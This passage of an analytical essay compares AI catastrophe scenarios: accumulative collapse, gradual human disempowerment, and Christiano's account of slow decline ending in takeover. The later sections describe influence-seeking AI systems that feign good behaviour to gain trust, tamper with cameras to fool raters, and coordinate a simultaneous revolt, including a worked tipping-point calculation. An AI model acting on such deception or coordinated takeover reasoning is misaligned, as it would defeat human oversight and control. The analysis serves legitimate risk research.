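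The scenario's trigger is surprisingly large. Kasirzadeh says in her introduction that once systems are fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could set off cascading failures, but the trigger here is a coordinated attack that blacks out much of three continents. Such an attack might do terrible damage even to a society with honest media and full employment, so the scenario doesn't show how much the preceding decline contributed. A better test would keep the decline and replace the attack with something routine, such as a storm that brings down a few power lines. If the collapse still followed, the decline would clearly be responsible.

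The slow path therefore ends in a sudden event that takes considerable skill and planning. She calls the attack "orchestrated" but doesn't say who carried it out. It could be criminals, a hostile state or AI systems acting on their own, and the last possibility would bring the scenario much closer to a takeover. She does describe the attack as the culmination of growing threats from insecure devices, so the earlier decline creates both the vulnerability and the means of attack.

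Some of the other harms contribute less, and the new pathogens play no part in the ending. Surveillance and the loss of rights may have increased distrust, but a state that watches everyone might also be better at putting down riots. Lost trust has the clearest effect, because it explains why a blackout that engineers could repair would lead to lasting disorder.

### What a threshold does

Kasirzadeh mentions catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual changes can cause sudden jumps, but considers it too technical to apply in her paper. One equation is enough to illustrate the idea. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not measure any real society. Let x be how well a society functions and s the stress on it, and let functioning change over time according to

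dx/dt = x − x³ − s

The left-hand side is the rate at which functioning changes, and it is positive when the society is improving. Without stress, the rate is zero when the society is healthy (x = 1), when it has collapsed (x = −1), and at the dividing line between them (x = 0). A society at 0.5 improves, because 0.5 − 0.125 is positive, and returns to 1. A society at −0.5 gets worse until it reaches −1.

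A shock is a sudden drop in x. An unstressed society recovers from any shock smaller than 1.0, because it stays above the dividing line. Stress lowers the healthy state and raises the dividing line, so a smaller shock is enough to push the society across:

| Stress | Healthy state | Dividing line | Shock needed for collapse | Recovery time after a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
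| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 10.5 |

(Recovery times are multiples of the time at zero stress.)

Without stress, a shock of 0.5 takes the society from 1.00 to 0.50, and it recovers. At a stress of 0.30, the same shock takes it from 0.79 to 0.29, below the dividing line at 0.34, and it collapses. This illustrates the accumulative hypothesis, because the earlier stress determined whether the society survived the shock.

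An observer could easily miss the loss of resilience. When stress rises from 0 to 0.30, everyday functioning falls by only about a fifth, while the size of the shock needed to cause collapse falls by more than half. Recovery time is a better warning sign because it more than doubles. Recovery slows because a small shock fades at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the healthy state, and this rate approaches zero as x nears its limit.

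The limit is the highest value of x − x³ for positive x, about 0.385, which occurs at x = 0.577. If stress exceeds it, the rate of change is negative at every positive x, so the society has no healthy state to return to and collapses without a trigger. Kasirzadeh's definition requires a trigger, but in this model one is necessary only if stress stops rising before it reaches 0.385. If stress keeps rising, a trigger only makes the collapse happen sooner.

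Easing the stress slightly doesn't reverse the collapse. If stress rises to 0.39, the society falls to about −1.16. If a new government then brings stress back to 0.35, a healthy state exists again at 0.71, but the society stays collapsed because it is far below the dividing line at 0.43. Even removing all the stress leaves it at −1. Restoring it by changing stress alone would require stress below −0.385, which means active support from outside. Alternatively, a large one-off improvement could lift the society over the dividing line. The improvement needed is about 1.46 at a stress of 0.30 and 1.00 at zero stress.

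The equation takes stress as an input, but whether stress accumulates depends on how quickly society repairs it. Suppose that new AI harms add 0.05 to the stress each year. If society repairs a quarter of the existing stress each year, stress levels off at 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20, and only a shock larger than 0.67 can cause a collapse. If it repairs only a tenth, stress rises toward 0.50 and passes 0.385 after about 15 years. Because harms arrive at the same rate in both cases, a long list of AI harms is weak evidence for the accumulative hypothesis without evidence that societies are slow to repair them.

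Nobody has calibrated such a model. Researchers would have to decide what counts as stress and estimate society's current state. The threshold of 0.385 applies only to this equation. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of any real threshold to future work and proposes computer simulations and tests against historical data as next steps. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Without a calibrated model, there is little basis for ranking either hypothesis above the other.

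### From collapse to permanence

A single number for the whole world also cannot show that places can collapse separately and help one another recover. This matters for the first objection Kasirzadeh considers, that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. When the western Roman Empire fell, for example, the eastern half lasted almost another thousand years.

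She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This partly answers the objection, because past collapses are a poor guide to a collapse of every region at once. No neighbour could then send food or engineers, or preserve the knowledge that others had lost.

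But the reply is about how far a collapse would spread, and the objection is also about how long it would last. The pandemic reached almost every country, yet societies kept functioning and recovered much of what they had lost. Vaccines and research spread through the same connections as the virus and the shortages. Connections can widen a collapse but also speed up recovery, and which effect is stronger will depend on what survives.

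The scenario also doesn't fit this reply well. Her answer depends on tight interconnection, but the scenario's two blocs have separate technologies and financial systems, which should make it harder for a failure in one to spread to the other. Hostility between them could still lead to war, but that is a different mechanism.

The difference between a collapse and a permanent collapse is central to Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and they require a separate argument for each step toward these outcomes. For example, evidence that a failure would spread doesn't show that people would be unable to recover. In their account, a collapse is irreversible only if humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable future. Recovery doesn't have to bring back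 today's institutions or technologies. A catastrophe could kill billions of people without meeting this standard, because the survivors' descendants might rebuild.

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends before that point, with recovery "extremely challenging" and "the potential for irreversible collapse", and doesn't describe the following decades. The blackouts might even remove part of the cause, because the propaganda systems, trading programs and networks of hijacked devices would mostly stop working without electricity. In the equation, this would reduce the stress and lower the improvement needed for recovery from 1.46 towards 1.00. But war and hunger would add stress, and could easily outweigh the reduction.

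The equation also doesn't support the claim that the collapse would be permanent. It explains why a society might stay collapsed after the original problem had eased, but in the equation a large enough improvement always leads to recovery. A permanent collapse would require an added factor that prevents any such improvement, such as the loss of essential knowledge or resources, or a group in power that blocks reconstruction. Kasirzadeh doesn't include any of these in the ending.

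*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) leads to much the same conclusion, using highly simplified simulations of long-term futures that are not about AI risk. In a scenario designed for rebuilding, civilisation collapsed early and then recovered about 7.5 times on average. In another part of the paper, fast resource depletion combined with weak recovery led to as many as eight collapses, whereas slow depletion and strong recovery prevented collapse. These results illustrate that predicting collapse is different from predicting permanent collapse, which depends on what a model assumes about rebuilding. They are not evidence that a real civilisation would recover, because the rates of depletion and recovery were assumptions.

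One could weaken the hypothesis to avoid the problem. Kasirzadeh mentions a version about catastrophic risk instead of existential risk, which requires only a severe global collapse. This version is considerably easier to defend, and the distinction would hardly matter to most people alive at the time. But adopting it means giving up the claim that accumulated harm can lead to the same outcome as a takeover by a superintelligence.

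The other objection she considers is that the accumulative model is too complicated to be useful, because nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions combine. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that monitoring could detect warning signs, and she bases proposals for governance on this idea. But realism alone doesn't make a model useful. If almost any set of social problems could count as the early stages of a collapse, no observation would count against the hypothesis. Measuring recovery times would be a proper test, since the hypothesis predicts that they will lengthen as AI harms accumulate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also challenges the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues cite the accumulative hypothesis as related work, but their account of gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse, so most of these difficulties don't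 affect it.

### The outages of November 2026

A week of technology failures in November 2026 is a small real case to compare with the hypothesis. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes disruptions at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency.

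The Microsoft failure roughly followed the four stages of systems analysis. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the servers that connect users to its email service had a hidden defect. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced the servers' capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto them, and North American use was at its peak. The servers would normally have coped with this combination, but the extra load exposed the defect, which had been there since a July update, and they stopped responding. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) describes a cascade in which a 14 per cent cut in capacity, combined with the shift in traffic, put more than 80 per cent of the affected servers out of action.

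A hidden weakness and an ordinary load thus caused a failure that reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). This is much closer to a "modest perturbation" than the attack in the 2040 scenario. But the system recovered. Email was down for almost 24 hours, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that no messages were lost.

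The next day, a fault in the FAA's communications network grounded flights across the United States. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, by the Newsweek editor Lars Hanson (2026), reports that instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Equipment was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilised after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. Flights stopped at about 3:30 p.m. and did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

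The organisations involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which an upgrade from copper to fibre made worse. Officials blame a faulty router installation in Arkansas (Associated Press, *FAA Ground Stop Caused by Faulty Router Installation, Officials Say*, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the installed device, told Burke (*L3Harris Technologies*, 2026) that the device had worked "exactly as it was configured". All these explanations concern ordinary equipment, and the FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

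Nobody has found a common cause for the week's failures either. The government and most of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. A cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident. The accumulative hypothesis predicts not only many failures, but also that failures in different sectors will make one another worse. The email outage and the ground stop happened within two days of each other, yet neither appears to have worsened the other.

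AI played a small and indirect part. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to it. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Clayton said that some of the NSA's systems failed to restart afterwards. In this account, a useful AI tool found flaws faster than people could safely fix them, and no AI system malfunctioned or attacked anyone. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on this kind of ordinary strain, but this is a single case and the damage was temporary.

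The recoveries are only partly reassuring, because they show that the shocks were smaller than the margin at the time but not how large the margin was. In the equation, a society under a stress of 0.30 recovers from a shock of 0.40, as an unstressed one does, but more slowly. The engineers also had working electricity and telephones, which the blackout in the 2040 scenario would take away. The ground stop was the longest in the United States for 25 years, but one long outage is not enough to show that the margin is shrinking. Researchers would have to compare recovery times for similar failures over many years.

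## The case for a gradual loss of human influence

The accumulative hypothesis ends with a society that stops working, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require any such breakdown. The economy, the culture and the state might run better than ever while people permanently lose their say over them, so an observer watching for failing institutions could miss it completely.

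The argument starts from two reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people. A factory owner who wants output has to pay workers, a government that wants taxes has to let its citizens earn a living, and a newspaper needs readers. Kulveit and colleagues think the unplanned influence this need gives people matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. AI that can do the work removes the need for people. It also weakens their deliberate influence, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

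Proponents of this view argue that dependence on people limited how badly institutions could treat them, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. With AI doing the work, such a system could carry on. They don't claim that institutions have always treated people well, since states have seized property and organised genocides with human staff.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. Firms now produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because firms need their work.

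Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could learn the new work too. A human expert needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers who hire people must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules, few of which apply to AI. Students and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, so people fall behind before the AI is ready.

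Wages could rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. This happens in a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. A likely reason is that cheap AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable at first, but eventually too many people compete for the few that are left.

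The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may get richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for scarce resources and suppliers stop making things that only people buy. Entertainment might be almost free while housing is unaffordable. A small share of a huge economy could still feed and house everyone, so for the severe outcome to follow from the mild one, people would also have to lose the ability to claim that share. That ability depends largely on the state.

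### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Until now, these could spread only through people. A recipe or a method of settling disputes spread because it helped the people who used it. Harmful ideas spread too, but a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive one tended to fail, and the idea usually disappeared with it. If AI systems write, recommend and read most cultural material, an idea could thrive without a healthy human community to sustain it.

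Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and the example is only a partial fit, since Sydney still depended on human attention and became famous because people found it fascinating.

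*Gradual Disempowerment* illustrates relative disempowerment in culture by comparing humanity's position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while having little effect on the direction of society. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-driven movements would use people as a resource in conflicts that those people barely understand.

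The claim about culture is the most speculative part of the argument. As long as people hold most of the money and votes, anyone who wants either has to keep their attention. Media therefore has to appeal to people, even if it isn't good for them, and culture continues to depend on them. The economy or the state would probably have to stop depending on people before culture could.

### The state

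Governments have depended on their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A country that needed skilled workers had to educate them, and one that needed a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Dictators also need guards, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

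AI could replace all of these people. Taxes on AI profits would replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would need few human operators and could stop a protest before it grew. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens, or even politicians, to follow without AI help. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

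The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. People who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Citizens of several Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have little say over who rules, which is close to relative disempowerment.

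But resource income does not determine how a country is governed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in who pays for them. The comparison with oil states also has a flaw that understates the danger, however, because these states still need people to staff their ministries and armies. No government has yet been able to do without taxpayers and soldiers at the same time, so no existing case tests the whole claim.

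### How a loss in one domain weakens the others

The state can regulate the market, and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads between the three domains as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both legislation and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the resulting policies would increase their profits further.

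A defence can also move the problem somewhere else:

| Defence | What it protects | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income | People's purchasing power | People's hold over the state, which no longer needs their taxes and now controls their income |
| The state restricts manipulative AI media | Culture | Free debate, because officials decide what people may see |
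| Voters get more direct power over the state | Democratic control | The state's protection from manipulated public opinion |

Government payments are the most important case because they are the obvious answer to falling wages. A worker can threaten to stop working, but a person who lives on government payments has nothing comparable to withhold. The payments would then last only as long as the government wanted to continue them or voters could still remove it from office.

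If the connections carry influence of either kind, however, they could also spread a recovery. A government that still answers to voters could break up a powerful company, and a public that distrusts AI could elect such a government. The downward spiral therefore also requires that firms, governments and individuals all have reasons to use more AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates such a spiral. In the simulation, people's capacity to contest AI decisions fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with formal procedures for challenging decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for serious problems. The simulation shows that the story is coherent, but the dates depend on assumed rates and are not forecasts.

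### Why the loss might be permanent

Gradual disempowerment could happen even as society becomes more robust, whereas the accumulative hypothesis requires a fragile society. Automated power grids, for example, might recover from storms faster than today's grids do, so recovery times would not show that people were losing influence. The usual measures of success would also be misleading, since GDP counts a data centre that serves other data centres in the same way it counts a hospital.

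The claim that this loss of influence would be permanent still needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could permanently lose influence while remaining numerous and prosperous. They call this existential only if people have lost the practical ability to set goals, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI does not establish either condition. People depend on electricity, for example, but can still change the laws that govern power companies.

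The argument that this loss would be permanent is strongest for influence over the state. People who lacked political power in the past gained it by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight, and by threatening revolt. AI could make all of these ineffective at once. A population that noticed its mistake fifty years late would then lack these means of correcting it. If even a few essential jobs still required people, those workers would keep some bargaining power, so whether the loss is permanent depends on how complete the automation is.

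### If every AI serves its user

The main objection is that people would use AI to prevent this loss of influence. Suppose researchers solve alignment for individual systems, so that each AI faithfully does what its user wants without being much less capable. A company director could ask, "If we continue like this, will I still be in control in twenty years?" The AI would answer honestly. If the answer was no, the director would ask what to do about it, and the AI would help.

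Directors, shareholders and politicians have selfish reasons to keep their power, so they would avoid arrangements that took it away, even if they were neither wise nor public-spirited. They would not have to make every decision themselves. An owner who lets an AI run a company still has power if he chooses how to spend the profits. An AI gathering resources for its owner could use the same methods as one gathering them for itself, and the only difference would be who decides what the resources are for. Critics therefore question how every human could lose influence if shareholders still own the companies and their AI systems are loyal. It seems more likely that a few people would hold enormous power.

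Proponents reply that competition can lead people to give up control even when AI serves them well. In its profile of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how this might happen. A financial firm adopts an AI that trades better than people, and a politician wins an election with AI advice. Both see this as success, so their rivals copy them. Later, a board overrules its AI and the share price plunges, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. At each stage the AI does what its users ask, and those who ask it to do the most have an advantage.

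Whether this removes people from power depends on whether keeping them in charge slows growth every year or imposes only a one-time cost. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth. In the first, AI makes every decision and wealth grows by 30 per cent a year. In the second, people must approve major decisions, and the delays reduce growth to 25 per cent. After 25 years the second group is about 265 times as rich as when it started, but its share of the combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 27 per cent. After 100 years its share is 2 per cent. If human approval instead costs the second group a tenth of its wealth once, and both groups then grow equally fast, its share stays at 47 per cent.

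Critics expect making AI loyal to be roughly a one-off competitive disadvantage. Once an AI is reliably loyal, it can work at full speed while its owners decide only the final aims. Defenders of the argument expect the disadvantage to recur, because each new generation of AI brings a new choice between safety and strength. A loyal AI might truthfully offer to build a successor that would beat every rival and have a 90 per cent chance of being loyal too. An owner who accepted ten such offers would have only about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding a disloyal system. But that failure would be misalignment brought on by competition, so the example does not show that people would lose control even if all AI systems were loyal.

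The two sides also make different assumptions about coordination. The strongest form of the objection requires no coordination, because it holds that each person's wish to keep power is enough to prevent a loss of influence. A weaker form assumes that AI would make agreements easier by finding terms that suit everyone and checking that everyone keeps to them. Kulveit and colleagues assume that rivalry between firms and states continues, and that limits on AI fail unless nearly everyone adopts them, because otherwise the countries where people have the least influence could have the strongest economies. An honest AI can correctly tell a director that all firms would be better off slowing down together and that the director's own firm will go bankrupt if it slows down alone, but it cannot make the rival firms agree to slow down.

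The objection also assumes that serving people "faithfully" means protecting their long-term interests, which must sometimes involve disappointing them. Customers may prefer to buy an AI that gives them what they want today, and such an AI may flatter them and make choices for them that they later regret.

Overall, the objection is convincing against the claim that nobody would keep any power. It offers much less reassurance to people who own no AI companies and hold no office, because an AI loyal to someone else has no duty to them. They could lose their influence while a small group keeps control, and Kulveit and colleagues have not shown why that group would eventually lose control too. *Why do we need social singularity?* also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption, although public resistance might stop or delay it.

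### Whether owning capital would protect people

If wages disappear, people with shares in AI companies would still receive a growing income from the profits, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous for some time. But many people own little or nothing, and would have to rely on a government that no longer needed them.

Even the owners might lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to the entrepreneurs who controlled the new source of wealth. But the aristocrats remained rich for a long time, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Owners who spend part of their returns would also slowly fall behind businesses that reinvest everything, as the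 cautious companies did in the calculation above.

Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. A state that no longer needed its citizens could tax their shares heavily or confiscate them. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered a future in which people become too weak to defend their property rights. Capital could therefore replace people's wages but not their political power, which they would need to keep the capital.

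### What the data show so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the process by measuring the share of GDP that goes to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures still influence results. The figures available in 2026 instead mainly measure jobs and conversations with chatbots.

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, a low rate that shows no mass replacement of workers. However, Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, and someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. These figures do not identify AI as the cause, since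 retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a workforce, and investment in AI helped manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs. Low unemployment is also weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, because in the model of Kulveit and colleagues people do well until automation is far advanced.

Call centres are a better place to look for early effects, because chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and those were the latest eight. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the other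 work kept growing, so a general slump in office work can't explain the change. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, though. Of the workers who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 per cent went into better-paid fields such as technical support or software, and half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The decline is not universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, although this figure includes information technology and other office services. Even a clear loss of jobs to AI would be weak evidence of a loss of political influence, because call-centre workers can still vote and governments still depend on their taxpayers when employment in one occupation falls by about 5%.

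The most detailed evidence on reliance comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Who's in Charge?* counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

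Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as the chatbot confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions they regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had written, in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, because many people never return to tell a chatbot about their regret. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, severe potential for distorted beliefs would appear in about 76,000.

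The ratings are approximate. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference can turn a "moderate" case into a "severe" one. The differences between topics are more reliable because they are large. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

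Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. They could not determine why, and the mix of users who chose to leave ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. Their approval was also higher than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but lower when they had acted against their own values. This is some evidence that people will prefer an AI that pleases them to one that protects their interests, although the users had no better answer to compare.

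Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person with false beliefs can still have a vote that counts, and a person can lack influence even if they see the world accurately. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two problems could be connected through work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much, important work will reflect human values less even before AI replaces anyone. They can't test this with their data, because they studied single conversations with one company's chatbot and did not track how the users worked or voted.

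## Accounts in which slow change ends in a sudden takeover

Neither gradual disempowerment nor the usual story of a sudden takeover requires the other, but some writers combine them. In their accounts, people spend years handing work and decisions to AI systems, which then use the control they have been given to take the rest.

### Christiano's two parts

Paul Christiano gave the best-known version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first part, the "whimper", rests on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no quick way to measure whether he has decided well. Machine learning is largely trial and error on a huge scale, so it helps far more with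 easily measured goals than with others.

Police systems, for example, reduce reported crime partly by suppressing complaints. Investors grow richer on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. People correct the measures for a while, but when the corrections become too complicated, they automate that job as well. A state that stops to think falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

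The second part, the "bang", adds AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Training keeps systems that perform well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well so that people deploy and trust it. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes systems in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the intended goal before any system is clever enough to benefit from pretending to have it.

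Influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. A few misbehave early, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs, and people deal with them. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system can expect to gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because society would first become unable to recover when it was already weakened. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and the failures spread.

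The first part makes the second possible because it creates the dependence. It also makes the second harder to detect, because once measures have drifted from reality, people struggle to tell a system that pursues a bad measure from one that has stopped pursuing the measure. Christiano sees no clean line between the two. Quickly correcting every small failure can also make matters worse, because society may then never see a medium-sized failure that would serve as a warning.

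This ending resembles Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", except that it leaves behind powerful systems that people probably cannot remove, which would explain why the loss is permanent. But this explanation requires misaligned systems, which the accumulative hypothesis does not require.

Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction. Military leaders issue an order one day and find that their automated forces do not carry it out. They try to respond, but the response relies on similar systems and fails in the same way. People had already lost control, but they discover this only when they try to exercise it.

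### Whether the slow story includes an army

Commenting on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording led readers to think that no robot armies seize the world in his scenarios. Shulman cited a Vox article that presented the first part of the post as a story of human irrelevance and took "influence" in the second part to mean social influence over people. On Shulman's reading, any effective army would be robotic by then, so the AI systems would control a force that humanity could not defeat even if it united.

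Christiano mostly agreed. He said that "influence" included control of the military and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He thought failure would probably come before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to win than a clean war. He also thought that focusing on armies might make unity look like a solution, when it would only buy time.

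Christiano partly maintained his position on the first part. He thought developers could probably train systems to avoid killing people by having human raters judge videos of the expected results, but the videos would still look fine after people had lost control of events. Shulman replied that a system might tamper with the cameras. Christiano thought this would happen late, because most routes to tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and report.

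He conceded that the first part is also misleading because he expected an AI takeover to follow it within about a year, as AI would be advancing very fast by then. He had focused on the slow part because it contains people's last chances to change the outcome. He added that if a vast structure is capturing the Sun's energy in 2050, few will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

This exchange weakens the contrast between slow and sudden scenarios. A historian looking back on Christiano's scenario would record a sudden takeover after a confused year or two, while someone living through those years would see a gradual decline with no obvious turning point. Whether a scenario counts as slow depends partly on where the writer ends it, because the events described may still lead to a takeover by force even if the writer never mentions one.

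Shulman also doubted that gradual disempowerment could last for generations. In Shulman's view, if AI were fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Another commenter pointed out that a slightly misaligned system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so using AI to build better-aligned AI works only if people can check its answers.

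### Why many systems would turn at once

The bang Christiano describes involves many AI systems with different owners. In the same comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned why they would fail together, since the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reason to police one another. He noted that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that nobody expects this to happen. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that it doesn't take much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. He later lost some confidence in the scenario because it leaves unclear which systems must fail and whether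 they need to control the military.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, gives a fuller answer by comparing the situation to a coup. He imagines a world in which AI systems run warehouses and data centres, write most code, would fight any war, and do most of the work of monitoring one another. A system that rebels alone gains nothing, because the others will stop it. If it expects the others to rebel too, joining them may be its best choice. General obedience and general rebellion are therefore both stable, and something has to push the systems from one to the other. A war could do this by slowing human responses, or a few early defections could convince the remaining systems that people were losing control.

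A calculation with invented numbers shows how gradual automation can make a revolt easier to start. Suppose each system, like the one in the earlier example of waiting, attempts a takeover only if the chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. If that chance equals the share of systems that rebel, a revolt spreads only after more than 60 per cent have joined. Now suppose that people automate their police, armies and monitoring, and the chance of success rises to three times the share that rebels. The tipping point falls to 20 per cent. At twelve times the share, it falls to 5 per cent, and a local accident might be enough to start a revolt that spreads. The systems' goals stay the same as automation increases, and an observer would see only good behaviour during that time.

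Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put their plausibility at "tens of percent". The argument also depends on the most capable systems sharing the same fault. That is more likely if companies train them by similar methods, and less likely if some systems really side with people.

### A sudden ending without a hidden goal

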